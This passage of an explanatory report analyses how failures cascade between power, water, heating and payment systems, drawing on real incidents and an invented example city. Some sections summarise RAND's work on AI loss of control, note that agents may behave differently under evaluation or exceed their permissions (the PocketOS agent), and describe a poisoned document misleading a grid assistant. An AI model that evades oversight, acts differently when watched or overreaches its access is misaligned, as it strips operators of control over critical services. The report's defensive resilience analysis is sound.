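Another criticism concerns how electricity moves. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, and the next failure may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated this on a model of the Polish grid (2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines) linked to a data network. A control centre received readings through the data network and could order rapid cuts in supply or demand to relieve overloaded lines.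 The researchers removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many places had a data link.

The more links there were between the grid and its data network, the better the grid survived, provided that data equipment had good batteries or failed only in proportion to the local power cut. The only design that did worse with more links was one in which generators and customers disconnected as soon as their data connection failed, a case Korkali and colleagues call extreme and far from industry standards. A boiler or pump that stops whenever it loses contact with a remote AI model has the same flaw. The benefit in the other designs also depends on the control centre choosing well, since the simulated one always took the best available action.

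*Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) describes a way to limit such cascades. The method first identifies the unavoidable failures, where equipment has lost its physical connection. It then redistributes the remaining power so that every connected data node keeps running and no line overloads. In many of the paper's scenarios, the result was close to the best possible.

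### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas and neighbouring states caused gas and electricity shortages that made each other worse. From 8 to 20 February, 1,045 generating units there had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts, according to the official inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

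Gas wells began to produce less between 8 and 13 February, before the worst of the power shortage. Many power stations burn gas, so this reduced their fuel supply while wind turbines and other generators were freezing. Soon after midnight on 15 February, the frequency of the Texas grid fell because demand exceeded supply. The grid operator, ERCOT, cut off customers to prevent a total collapse. Some of the cuts hit facilities that supplied gas to power stations, which reduced the fuel supply further.

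From 7 a.m. on 15 February to 1 p.m. on 17 February, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable in Texas, nearly half of the state's record winter demand. Across the region, operators ordered cuts totalling 23,418 megawatts, the largest controlled power cut in US history. They had difficulty rotating the cuts among customers as planned. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days.

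At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Some of those who died of carbon monoxide poisoning had been trying to keep warm. A mother and her seven-year-old daughter died after a car ran inside their garage.

The water supply failed too, after pipes froze and burst. Some pipes probably froze because homes had lost heating, which would make that damage part of the cascade, but others would have frozen in such cold anyway. The weather also directly caused the first drop in gas production and the first generator failures. The Texas crisis therefore began as a common-cause failure, and the cascade between gas and power made it worse.

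### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread too fast for anyone to respond. A panel of 49 experts investigated it, and their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) was published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The report attributes the blackout to several weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage, rather than to a single cause. These weaknesses combined on a day when the voltage had been varying since 10:30 a.m.

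Generators help to hold down the voltage by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. When a generator disconnects, the grid loses that help, the voltage rises, and other generators may disconnect to protect themselves. ENTSO-E gives the sequence to the second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
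| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula's frequency falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The whole sequence took 24 seconds. Spain had equipment called shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to connect it by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff did not have time to connect the rest.

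Automatic protections also made the blackout harder to stop. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Automatic systems then disconnected customers, the usual remedy when a grid has too little generation. But this blackout began with too much voltage, and disconnecting customers could not stop it because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltage.

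Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that operators needed 12 hours to restore power in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The example city's full tanks would last 12 hours, so a similar city without backup power would have run out of water if it had been among the last in Spain to regain power.

ENTSO-E's panel investigated the electricity system. Its briefing describes the blackout's wider effects only as "major repercussions for citizens and society" and gives no figures for phones, payments or water. The investigation is therefore strong evidence of how failures cascade through a power grid, but not of how long those other services kept working without power.

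### The heating fault spreads through the example city

This invented scenario extends the earlier one about the faulty heating update to include the city's electricity network. The scheduling system that saves on electricity lets the water tanks run down to 30% by evening every day. Both of the waterworks' power lines come from the same electricity area, one of the ten with district heating, and the waterworks has no generator that can run its pumps.

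| Time | What happens | What would stop or shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 4 a.m. | The update closes the heating valves in all 900 substations | Installing it in a few substations first |
| Wednesday, 2:30 p.m. | Homes are at 16 °C. Engineers withdraw the update, but the substations do not respond | A plain thermostat in each substation that works without a connection |
| Wednesday, 6 p.m. | Technicians start on the substations by hand, and people come home and plug in heaters | Heated public halls, if more than three quarters of homes then leave their heaters off |
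| Wednesday, 7 p.m. | Switches cut power to ten areas with 45,000 homes. The waterworks stops, and so do the card terminals and cash machines in those areas | Rationing power by street before the switches trip; a second power line from another area |
| Wednesday, 8:10 p.m. | The tanks reach 20%, an interlock stops the booster pumps, and 10,000 people on high ground lose water | Full tanks at the start of the evening |
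| Wednesday, 9 p.m. | The electricity company reconnects the waterworks and starts rationing. Batteries in phone masts run out | Bigger batteries, or a guaranteed supply for the masts |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | A bank's fraud model has blocked 750 honest customers | A limit on how many accounts the model may block without approval |
| Thursday, 7 p.m. | The tanks are half full, and water returns to the high ground | Halving water use, which would bring this forward to about 3 a.m. |
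| Friday, 7 a.m. | Technicians open the last heating valves | Sending crews only where there is power, which would bring this forward to Thursday afternoon |

The tanks make the largest difference for the least money. The waterworks stops for two hours, during which the city uses 2,500 cubic metres. If the tanks hold 4,500 cubic metres at the start, they fall low enough to trigger the interlock, and 10,000 people are without water for almost a day. If they held 15,000, residents would not notice the stoppage.

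The power shortage delays the heating repairs, and the delay prolongs the shortage because, until their heating returns, people keep using the heaters that overload the network. If every home in an affected area runs a heater, the area needs 15.75 megawatts but can have only 8.75, so the company can supply about 56% of the homes at a time. Technicians cannot restart a heating substation in a basement without power, so crews who do not know the rationing schedule waste 44% of their visits, and the homes stay cold for another 15 hours. By Friday morning, an unheated home in the last buildings to be repaired would be at about 3 °C, and some pipes in its outside walls would probably have frozen.

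Card payments fail in the areas without power, but shops in the other ten areas can still take cards, so people with a car or a bus ticket can buy food there. Cash helps less than it would in a bank outage, because a supermarket without power or working tills may not open at all. Customers from the affected areas shop in unfamiliar places and buy heaters late at night, so the fraud model flags 1% of the 75,000 account holders among them. The bank can review 300 cases a day, so it clears the last one on Saturday, after the power, water and heating have recovered.

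After the faulty update, all the equipment works as designed. The switches protect the cables, the interlock protects the booster pumps, and the fraud model reacts to unusual spending. Carhart and colleagues describe a similar real case, a 2019 disruption at London's Victoria and London Bridge stations. Every component worked within its operating rules, and the backups never started because the power system did not fail badly enough to trigger them.

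### What AI adds to a cascade

In their review for CSIRO, Thapa and colleagues argue that AI changes how failures spread between services. The decisions of AI systems can pass from one service to another faster than people can react. Operators that share a model can fail together, and protective systems that use AI can make a disturbance worse. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin, and only 23 of the 226 sources they reviewed relate to the spread of failures between systems. The review is mainly about attacks, but accidents could follow some of the same routes. In one example, an attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant for grid operators relies on, and an operator under pressure accepts the assistant's unsafe advice. An outdated manual could mislead the assistant in the same way.

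Speed matters more for some services than for others. Thapa and colleagues say that physical failures spread over hours, while AI decisions spread at the speed of software. But the Iberian blackout took 24 seconds without any AI, so people were already too slow to stop a cascade inside a power grid. In a heating network, an AI system can close 900 valves at once. The homes still take hours to cool, but the speed adds danger because the fault reaches every building before the first complaint. Payments have no stored heat or water to slow the effect, so a fraud model's bad decision reaches the customer at the till within seconds.

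The claim about shared models has better support, from the matching errors of different language models and from the CrowdStrike outage. Such common-cause failures determine how many places fail at first. How far the failure then spreads depends on the links between services. In the example city, the update shut off the heat in all ten areas at once, and the failure spread through the electricity supply to the water supply.

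The best evidence that protective systems can make a failure worse comes from ordinary automation. In Spain, each generator that disconnected to protect itself raised the voltage for the rest. In Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026, El Cronista reported, software moved connections from frozen servers to working ones and overloaded them. Thapa and colleagues expect AI to cause similar failures when neighbouring protective agents react to each other's actions, or when an attacker exploits the point at which a model changes its decision, but they cite no accident in which this has happened. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, by contrast, automatic control made the Polish grid more robust in two of the three designs. But their controller had access to the state of the grid and always made good decisions, which an AI system with a faulty sensor or a forecast for a day in May cannot do.

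## Whether people can take over in time

Grid staff in Spain had seconds to stop the blackout of April 2025, too little time to do anything. Water and heating companies usually have hours, and a household with enough cash has days. People prevent the harm if they can do four things before the buffer runs out:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < buffer

Timing starts when the AI system makes its mistake, which may be long before an alarm sounds. The margin is the buffer minus the intervention time. It is negative in all of the example city's invented failures, with shortfalls ranging from less than an hour to more than two days.

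| Failure | Buffer | Intervention time | Too late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut with the water tanks at 30% | 1 hour 10 minutes, until the high ground loses water | 2 hours | 50 minutes |
| Drifting flow meter at the waterworks | 24 hours, until the high ground loses water | 33 hours | 9 hours |
| Faulty heating update | 10.6 hours, until homes cool to 16 °C | 34 hours for the last substation | 23 hours |
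| Faulty fraud model | 72 hours, for a household with the advised cash | 130 hours for the last customer | 58 hours |

The delays come at different steps. At the waterworks, nearly all the time passes before anyone believes there is a problem. If someone had driven to the tank when the alarm went off at 1 p.m. and found the fault within an hour, the utility would have had eight hours to spare.

Noticing sooner would not have kept the heating on, because the 30 technicians need almost twice as long to restart every substation by hand as the buffer lasts. To finish in time, the company would need 57 technicians who all set out the moment the valves closed.

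The bank can see by Wednesday morning that something is wrong, and it could lift every block within minutes. Lifting them takes more than five days because the bank reviews each case to avoid unblocking fraudsters.

A buffer also has to be usable when the controls fail. In the Minneapolis suburb of Golden Valley, the computer that controls a water tower stopped communicating, and valves closed automatically and cut the tower off from the network, according to Fox 9's *Twin Cities boil water advisory caused by technical failure, low pressure*. The valve closed on a Saturday night and crews reopened it on Sunday morning, Star Tribune's *Water advisory lifted Monday after schools, businesses closed* reports. Residents of three suburbs had to boil their water even though the tower still held water.

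### Noticing and understanding

Most control systems raise an alarm when a tank runs low, but the alarm has to reach someone. In Ephrata, in Washington State, a cast-iron water main cracked on the night of 31 August 2025. The control system logged a low reservoir at 10:54 p.m., but a faulty phone line stopped the alert from reaching staff. They first heard of the problem at 1:53 a.m., because a resident had phoned the local dispatch centre (Beston, 2025, *Ephrata releases findings following water leak incident*). It was a holiday weekend, when it can take several calls to find someone who is free. The crew could not see the leak until sunrise, and residents had to boil their water for a week.

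Those three hours would have used up a quarter of the example city's buffer if its tanks were full, and most of its 3.6-hour buffer if they were 30% full. Maple Plain, a small city in Minnesota, lost water pressure on 11 July 2026 after the radio link between its water tower and its treatment plant failed. The alarms that should have reported the lost link were off, according to the City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026).

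Too many alarms can delay an operator as much as no alarms. Suppose a fault sets off 200 alarms and an operator needs two minutes for each (both figures are invented). Checking them all takes 6 hours 40 minutes, and the important one will wait 3 hours 20 minutes on average. An AI system that sorts alarms can shorten this queue, but it can also put the important alarm last, as it does in the example city's water failure. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that AI decision-support systems can themselves overload operators with alerts, which delays their response or leads them to misread the situation.

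People take longest to understand a failure when the AI system keeps working and its wrong output looks normal. The night crew in Austin spent three hours looking for a broken pipe because of one technician's guess. A language model that writes the shift report could give a wrong explanation in much more convincing detail, and the next shift would base its work on it.

People who work with a reliable system also learn not to check it. Suppose an AI system makes one bad recommendation in 1,000, and checking each one takes five minutes. An operator would spend about 83 hours on checks for every mistake found, and few managers would pay for that. Thapa and colleagues call people's tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias. They list it with unsafe handovers and opaque recommendations among the ways people lose effective control. Their qualitative review of security research supports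 this mechanism but does not measure how often control-room operators miss errors.

### Deciding and acting

Once staff suspect the AI system, someone has to be willing to switch it off. Suppose a night without it costs €5,000 in overtime and more expensive electricity, and leaving a faulty system running costs €1 million. It is then worth switching off if the chance of a fault is above 0.5%. But the operator on duty will have to justify the €5,000 in the morning, and may not know whether the shift, the manager or the supplier should decide. Most people in that position would wait for much stronger evidence. Thapa and colleagues also list unclear responsibility between vendor and operator as a cause of slow diagnosis.

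Stepping in takes staff, and fewer are on duty at night, as at Richmond's waterworks. Wright (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, in *Testimony of Virginia Wright*, that many water systems also depend on outside engineering firms to operate and support them. This works well when one town has a problem. But if a shared fault hits 40 towns that use the same contractor, and its five technicians each spend three hours per town, the last towns wait a full day for the work to be finished.

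Wright, who manages an engineering programme at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also argued that old equipment has protected water customers because operators could still run it by hand and keep services going during cyberattacks. She urged Congress to make sure this ability is not "digitized away" as utilities modernise. She based her argument on past attacks and did not measure how quickly operators forget how to run a plant.

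Better automation gives operators less practice at taking over. Suppose an AI system hands control back to people three times a year at a plant with five shift teams. Each team gets a real takeover once every 20 months on average, and an operator who joined a year ago may never have had one. Drills can replace some of this practice. Wright recommends a "Day without Automation" exercise, in which a utility assesses whether it could operate if its digital systems were unreliable or gone. If the staff actually run the plant by hand for a day, the utility will also learn its intervention time, or at least the part that comes after someone has noticed the problem.

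### Minnesota, July 2026

A cyberattack gave many utilities such a test at once. On 26 and 27 July 2026, it targeted the control technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to a statement by the state's IT agency summarised in City of Minnetonka's *Minnetonka utilities not impacted by cyberattack* (2026). The agency counted every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, and not all of them lost service (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, 2026). For the crews, the effect was much like losing an AI controller without warning.

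In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found on Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Until workers took manual control of the pump, the town relied on the water in its tower and the city asked residents to use less, according to McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The city announced the outage at 9:34 a.m. and reported the plant back online just under two hours later, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* reports that the return to manual control took roughly 90 minutes.

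Those times are counted from when people learned of the failure. If Braham's pump stopped at about 12:30 a.m., when equipment in the city of Plymouth did, the outage lasted 11 hours, and Braham announced it only after nine hours. In that case, the tower would have mattered more than the speed of the repair.

Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, noticed the problem at once. Fourteen lift stations, which pump wastewater uphill, went offline at about 12:30 a.m., and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. Crews disconnected the systems from outside networks and ran everything by hand. Public works director Michael Thompson said in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that sewage could have backed up into basements if nobody had noticed quickly. According to City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026), crews restored the connections on Tuesday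 afternoon and watched the system overnight. By Tuesday afternoon they had worked by hand for about a day and a half. A week later they were still making manual checks.

Running the system by hand for that long takes a lot of staff. If each of the 16 sites takes 20 minutes including the drive (an invented figure), one crew needs more than five hours to visit them all, and the city needs six crews to visit every site once an hour.

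Maple Plain, which had lost pressure two weeks earlier, kept its water running this time. Its mayor declared a local emergency on 27 July and ended it two days later. The City of Maple Plain's *Cyber Security Incident-Update 07-29-26* (2026) credits the plant's staff and their contingency procedures, and quotes the mayor saying the declaration gave the city flexibility and resources. Ten days before the attack, the city had published its review of the earlier failure and had already made some corrections. The corrections may have helped, but the two failures were also different.

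The takeovers were possible because towers held water, the attack had not physically damaged Braham's plant, and staff still had pumps they could run by hand. Detecting the attack on Sunday also let officials warn other towns, the state's chief information security officer, John Israel, said, according to IBTimes UK. Other places did worse, and incidents in at least seven states included pressure losses, flooding and boil-water notices, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

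The Minnesota case is good evidence that small crews can replace failed controls within hours. It is weaker evidence about an AI system that keeps running but gives wrong orders, because staff can tell that something has failed when a pump stops or a tower stops sending signals.

### Why recovery has an order

When several services are down, a repair crew can fully restore a service only if everything it depends on is already working. Power and data networks therefore come first, since water pumps, heating substations and card terminals all need at least one of them. Card payments can return soon after both networks do. Heating has to wait for power and for enough water to refill its pipes, and cold buildings then take days to warm.

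Power and data networks also depend on each other, which can slow repairs. As an invented example, suppose a crew needs four hours to restore power with working phones and ten without, and the batteries in the phone masts last two hours. The crew does half the job before the phones fail, and the other half takes five hours, so the repair takes seven hours. If the batteries lasted two hours longer, the repair would take three hours less.

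A loop like this needs a part that can start on its own. Some power stations have a small generator that lets them restart without the grid (engineers call this a black start), and crews can carry radios that do not rely on phone masts. Without such a part, neither service can restart, because each needs the other. The valves that delayed Richmond's restart were a small example of this problem.

A repair may also depend on a distant supplier. The law firm Crowell, explaining advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, tells operators to look for recovery procedures that rely on licensing servers or business network connections. For example, a new controller might not start until it connects to the manufacturer, which it can't do while the internet is down. CISA's CI Fortify initiative tells operators to assume that telecommunications, vendors and service providers will be unreliable in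 a conflict. It asks them to plan to run in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports.

After an outage, an AI system that runs in a cloud data centre comes back only once power, the data network and the supplier's own service have returned. Staff would therefore have to run the plant by hand during the restart, when it is harder to run than usual. Even when automation is working, Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for each step in restoring a service, because a mistake there can do major harm. They would let automation balance a power grid, which has to happen within milliseconds, too fast for people.

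### RAND's proposals for an AI out of control

A utility can normally take over from its AI system by disconnecting it. An AI that people cannot easily stop requires somewhat different plans. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The faulty flow meter and heating update in the example city would not meet this definition because neither involves a general-purpose AI, but a language-model agent running uncontrolled in a utility's network could.

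Somani and colleagues divide the response into detection, escalation and containment. Detection is weak because governments and companies do not agree on which warning signs matter. It relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Anyone can also modify an open model without oversight. The researchers want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They also want better benchmarks, more information sharing and tracking of the computing power that AI uses.

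The main gap in escalation is the lack of a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report recommends that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, protect employees who raise concerns, and coordinate across sectors and borders. A utility has the same gap on a smaller scale if its night operator does not know when to switch the AI off.

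Containment may come too late if the AI has already gained control of significant resources. Firewalls and malware detection remain essential, but the researchers doubt they will be enough. They propose containment measures that work quickly and adapt to the incident, more research on how to contain an AI, and stronger protection for the files that make up a model. They also ask for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

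Most of these proposals concern AI developers and governments, so they could shorten the time to notice a failure and decide what to do, but would do little to keep a town supplied in the meantime. Gruetzemacher (2026) gives more weight to maintaining supplies in a framework for incidents in which an AI operates outside human control. The framework combines response, which means containing and neutralising the AI, with resilience, which includes preparing infrastructure and institutions. In the inequality, response shortens the intervention time and resilience can lengthen the buffer.

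### When society depends on an AI that stops

The most extreme case is a society in which AI does almost everything and then stops. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, where p(doom) is the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe a scenario in which AI can do every economically valuable task better than people and has taken over the main decisions. Even if its goals are good at first, it might not be able to correct them later. It might also "cease to function", which is one of the five ways they list for the scenario to go wrong.

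Their model of the economy shows why this would be so serious. Output depends on hardware, such as machines and computers, and on software, meaning the human or digital thinking that directs the hardware. In simplified form:

output = F(hardware, human thinking + digital thinking)

Machines produce little without people or AI to direct them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the economy needs machines and thinking in fixed proportions, and that people supply 1% of the thinking. If the AI stopped, output would fall to about 1% of its former level, even with every pump and power station undamaged. People could take over the thinking only as fast as they relearned the work.

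The buffer in that case is the stored food, fuel and treated water. The intervention time is how long people need to relearn jobs that nobody has done for years, without the AI that would have taught them. Neighbouring areas could not send crews, as they can after a local failure, because they would have lost the same system.

Keeping some plants under simple controls, with crews who regularly run them, would give people somewhere to start taking over when an AI fails. Growiec and Prettner expect economic pressure to work against such a reserve. In their account, companies that would rather leave some decisions to people may have to hand them to AI to compete with companies that do.

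## Limits, reserves and legal duties that contain a failure

In all the example city's failures, people take over too late, but some defences don't depend on anyone noticing in time. A limit can stop a bad command before it reaches a pump or a bank account. If the command gets through, a reserve, such as a full tank or cash at home, keeps people supplied. The law requires some of these defences and leaves others to the operator.

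### Limits on commands

The simplest limit is a fixed range for a setpoint. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers for about a month each on the heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. One planned ahead with a model of the house that engineers had fitted beforehand, while the other kept adjusting its model from new data. A fixed rule outside both controllers barred any setpoint below 17 °C.

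The occupants still reported discomfort three times during the month the learning controller ran. The first report came on the second day, when the house turned cold. In the other two cases, the setpoint and the room temperature were both 18 °C, which was within the permitted range and matched the night temperature the occupants had chosen.

An AI system rewarded for saving energy tends to drift towards the low-energy end of its range. The house averaged 18.3 °C with the learning controller, against 19.9 °C under its ordinary thermostat settings. It used about 21% less energy, but only 8% less once the researchers allowed for the cooler rooms. The lower limit therefore affects how cold a home gets in ordinary weeks as well as during a failure. Here it was 17 °C, a degree below the World Health Organization's recommended minimum.

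A limit on the setpoint also restricts only the command, so the room can still get colder if the heating stops. In the example city's heating failure, a plain thermostat in each substation could have reopened the valves when homes fell to 17 °C, at about 12:20 p.m. Homes would then have stayed near that temperature if the plant could raise its output in time. The thermostat needs its own sensor, and software updates must not be able to change it, or the same faulty update could disable it.

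### A rate limit, step by step

A rate limit restricts how far a command can move at once. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a system that calculates a new position every five minutes for the valves that cool hotel rooms, from 0 (closed) to 100 (open). Each command passes through a fixed formula that the AI cannot change:

new = clip(last + clip(requested − last, −10, +10), 0, 100)

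Here "clip" means limiting a number to the range between the two bounds. If a valve is at 80 and the model requests 0, the formula limits the requested change of −80 to −10, so the valve goes to 70, and five minutes later to 60. "Last" is the last command that the valve received, whoever gave it, so if an operator has set a valve to 30 by hand, the AI has to start from 30 when it resumes.

By this formula, a fully open valve needs ten commands to close, and the last comes 45 minutes after the first. The same limit on the example city's heating valves would have kept homes above 16 °C for only about 20 minutes longer, assuming the valves were fully open when the faulty update arrived and delivered heat in proportion to their opening. A limit of 10 points an hour would have added four and a half hours.

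But residents would also have phoned four and a half hours later, because they notice a failure only when their rooms get cold. The slower limit gives the operator more time only if an alarm reports commands that repeatedly exceed it. At 4:10 a.m., commands for 900 valves to close faster than the limit allows would be an obvious warning. A slow limit would also delay heating when a cold front arrived, because the valves would need nine hours to open fully. Engineers could reduce this delay by letting valves open faster than they close.

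Ali and colleagues have run their learning controller only in shadow mode, where it calculates commands for 104 units without sending them. The limit rarely came into play, and nobody has yet tested it with this controller on live valves. The researchers also removed a reward for using less energy than a target, because closing a valve would have produced the reward while the rooms became uncomfortable.

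### Harm inside the permitted range

Neither kind of limit would have prevented the example city's water failure. Production at 60% of demand was within the permitted range, and a rate limit would only have delayed the cut. A minimum level for the stored water would have worked better. Suppose a float switch starts every pump when the tanks fall to 60% full. The tanks reach that level at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, 12 hours after the mistake. The works then produces 1,500 cubic metres an hour while the city uses 1,250, so the tanks slowly refill and nobody loses water.

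Such a switch fails if its own sensor is wrong, and sensors do fail, as one did in Onawa. The switch also costs money, because the scheduling system can no longer run the tanks down to 30% and refill them with cheap power at night. As an invented example, suppose pumping takes half a kilowatt-hour per cubic metre and power costs 5 cents less per kilowatt-hour at night. Keeping another 4,500 cubic metres in reserve would then cost up to €112 a day, or €41,000 a year, which is about 21 cents per resident a year. The extra water would double the evening reserve from 3.6 to 7.2 hours.

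A model that keeps learning can also learn from bad data. Ali and colleagues forecast room temperatures with a separate model that learns from every new reading. Software rejects impossible readings and limits how much any one reading can change the model. After three recorded spikes of 3 to 5 °C, the forecasts settled within one to nine cycles, or at most 45 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that a corrupt reading within the permitted range still shifts the model once. A sensor that drifted by two degrees and stayed there would be a harder case, because it would shift the model in the wrong direction 288 times a day.

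### Narrow permissions

Limits on commands do little against an AI agent that can change the limits. In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent only the access its task needs, with credentials that expire when the job is done. They say the system should check an agent's permission each time it acts, not just at the start, and agents should not be able to extend their own privileges. Designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Either narrow access or required approval would have stopped the PocketOS agent.

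CISA and its partners recommended in December 2025 that plants send data out from the control network to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. This can work well for a forecasting model, but a model that moves valves needs a connection back into the plant, and the utility has to decide whether the savings justify opening one.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest dividing the work between agents that plan, read and act. They suggest that several agents should have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person as well when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they share a model or a sensor, as the two AI systems did in the example city's water failure.

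### Staged updates

The heating supplier updated all 900 substations at 4 a.m. If it had started with nine, the fault would have left 450 homes cold, and two technicians could have restarted those substations in three hours.

A small trial will usually miss a rare fault. If a bug affects one substation in 200, a trial in nine substations has about a 4% chance of including an affected one, and a trial in 90 has a 36% chance. Such a bug would leave only four or five buildings cold, though. A fault that is present everywhere but appears only under particular conditions is more dangerous. Microsoft's faulty fix ran worldwide for more than three months before heavy load exposed it, and a heating update that passes its trial in May might still fail in the first frost.

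Staging also delays security fixes, so an operator who waits a week before updating most of its equipment leaves that equipment exposed in the meantime. The old version must also be easy to restore, which it was not in the example city's heating failure. Ali and colleagues keep earlier versions of their controller on the device in each building, so restoring one means copying a file.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use than it would be for a pump controller. They recommend increasing an agent's access in steps and reducing it after a failure.

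### Varied suppliers

Buying from several suppliers limits how many homes one bad update can reach, but the effect depends on how the operator mixes them. In each area of the example city, the electricity network can support heaters in about 22% of homes. In one scenario, two suppliers each control half the substations.

- If the heating company mixes them within every area, a bad update leaves half the homes in all ten areas cold. Their heaters overload the network, and all ten areas lose power.
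- If each supplier has five areas to itself, the same update cuts power to five.
- With five suppliers mixed evenly, only 20% of the homes in each area are cold, and nobody loses power.

Using five suppliers also means managing five contracts, stocking five sets of spare parts and having technicians who know five systems. The suppliers may still share a model or a cloud region. Operators can find out by asking suppliers where they host their models and what software their products contain, as CISA and its partners advise.

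### Going back to simple control

A plant can return automatically to ordinary controllers when an AI system performs too poorly. CISA and its partners recommend setting the thresholds for this in advance and making sure that every process the AI runs can go back to traditional automation or manual control. They also advise operators to plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and to ask suppliers whether the product works without a permanent internet connection and whether the operator can switch off the AI features.

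Ali and colleagues built such a switch into their hotel system. A unit can move from shadow to active control after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it drops back automatically when the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap keeps units from switching back and forth. These thresholds might be tolerable for cooling hotel rooms, but a heating company would need much stricter ones when it is minus 10 °C outside.

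The switch fails if it relies on the same readings as the AI, such as those from the example city's faulty flow meter. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. The simple controller can also be out of date, for instance if its pumping schedule was set before a new housing estate was built.

The safe default depends on the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want AI agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, which suits office work. A heating pump that stops to wait for a person causes the failure the rule is meant to prevent, so its safe default is to keep running at a cautious setting.

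### The guidance and the case for autonomy

CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants. These models can produce plausible but false information, which an operator might act on. The agencies are less strict about other kinds of AI, but where such a system changes control logic, they recommend using thresholds or independent sensor readings to bring in a person. The May guidance refers readers to the December document for governing AI in plants and puts resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

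Operators have reasons to want more autonomy than this. At Hwaseong in South Korea, AI controls eight treatment steps and recalculates every one to five minutes. A person who had to approve each result would face between 96 and 480 decisions an hour. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a person "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it acts, from one "on the loop", who watches and can interrupt. They consider a person on the loop suitable for steady operation, and a person in the loop suitable for decisions with serious consequences.

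Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their learning controller in another house would take about six engineer-days, compared with nine for the other controller. Even one day could cost more than $1,000, or several years of energy savings in a typical home. To sell such a controller to thousands of households, a company has to remove nearly all the human work, including checking each home.

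Autonomous control may save a waterworks only a modest amount of money. At an invented price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the example city spends about €820,000 a year on pumping. Cutting that by 5%, the reduction in electricity costs that K-water reports, would save €41,000 a year, about what the larger evening reserve costs. Speed is a better argument for autonomy in water treatment, but a model can set chemical doses quickly without also controlling the reserve.

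### Reserves

Reserves protect people whatever caused the failure, including causes that nobody foresaw. All the costs and capacities in this table are invented.

| Reserve | What it provides in the example city | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored water | 7.2 hours in the evening if the tanks stay above 60% | About €41,000 a year in dearer electricity | Repairs, closed valves or a wrong gauge |
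| A generator at the waterworks | Normal pumping during a power cut | About 4,000 litres of diesel a day | No fuel, or a generator that doesn't start |
| Heated halls | Warmth for 500 people in each | 100 kilowatts per hall | Heat that comes from the failed network |
| Cash at home | Three days of basic purchases | €70 per person, or €1.40 a year in lost interest at 2% | Closed shops, or households with no money to spare |
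| Offline card payments | Up to €50 a day for each account holder | Unpaid purchases | Terminals without power |

Reserves often fail for reasons unrelated to their size, such as Richmond's old batteries or the closed valves at Golden Valley's water tower. An operator can find such problems only by using the reserve from time to time, for example by running the waterworks on its generator for a day. Fuel needs a separate plan, because a regional power cut sends every generator owner to the same suppliers.

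A heated hall uses 0.2 kilowatts of electricity per person, compared with about 0.9 for a 2-kilowatt heater in a home with two or three people. But more than three quarters of the example city's 100,000 people on district heating would have to leave their heaters off to keep the electricity network from tripping, and sheltering them would take 156 halls of 500 people each. A city with 10 or 20 halls should therefore reserve them for people whom cold harms most, such as the very old and the chronically ill, and not count on them to prevent a power cut. The halls also need a source of heat other than the failed district heating network.

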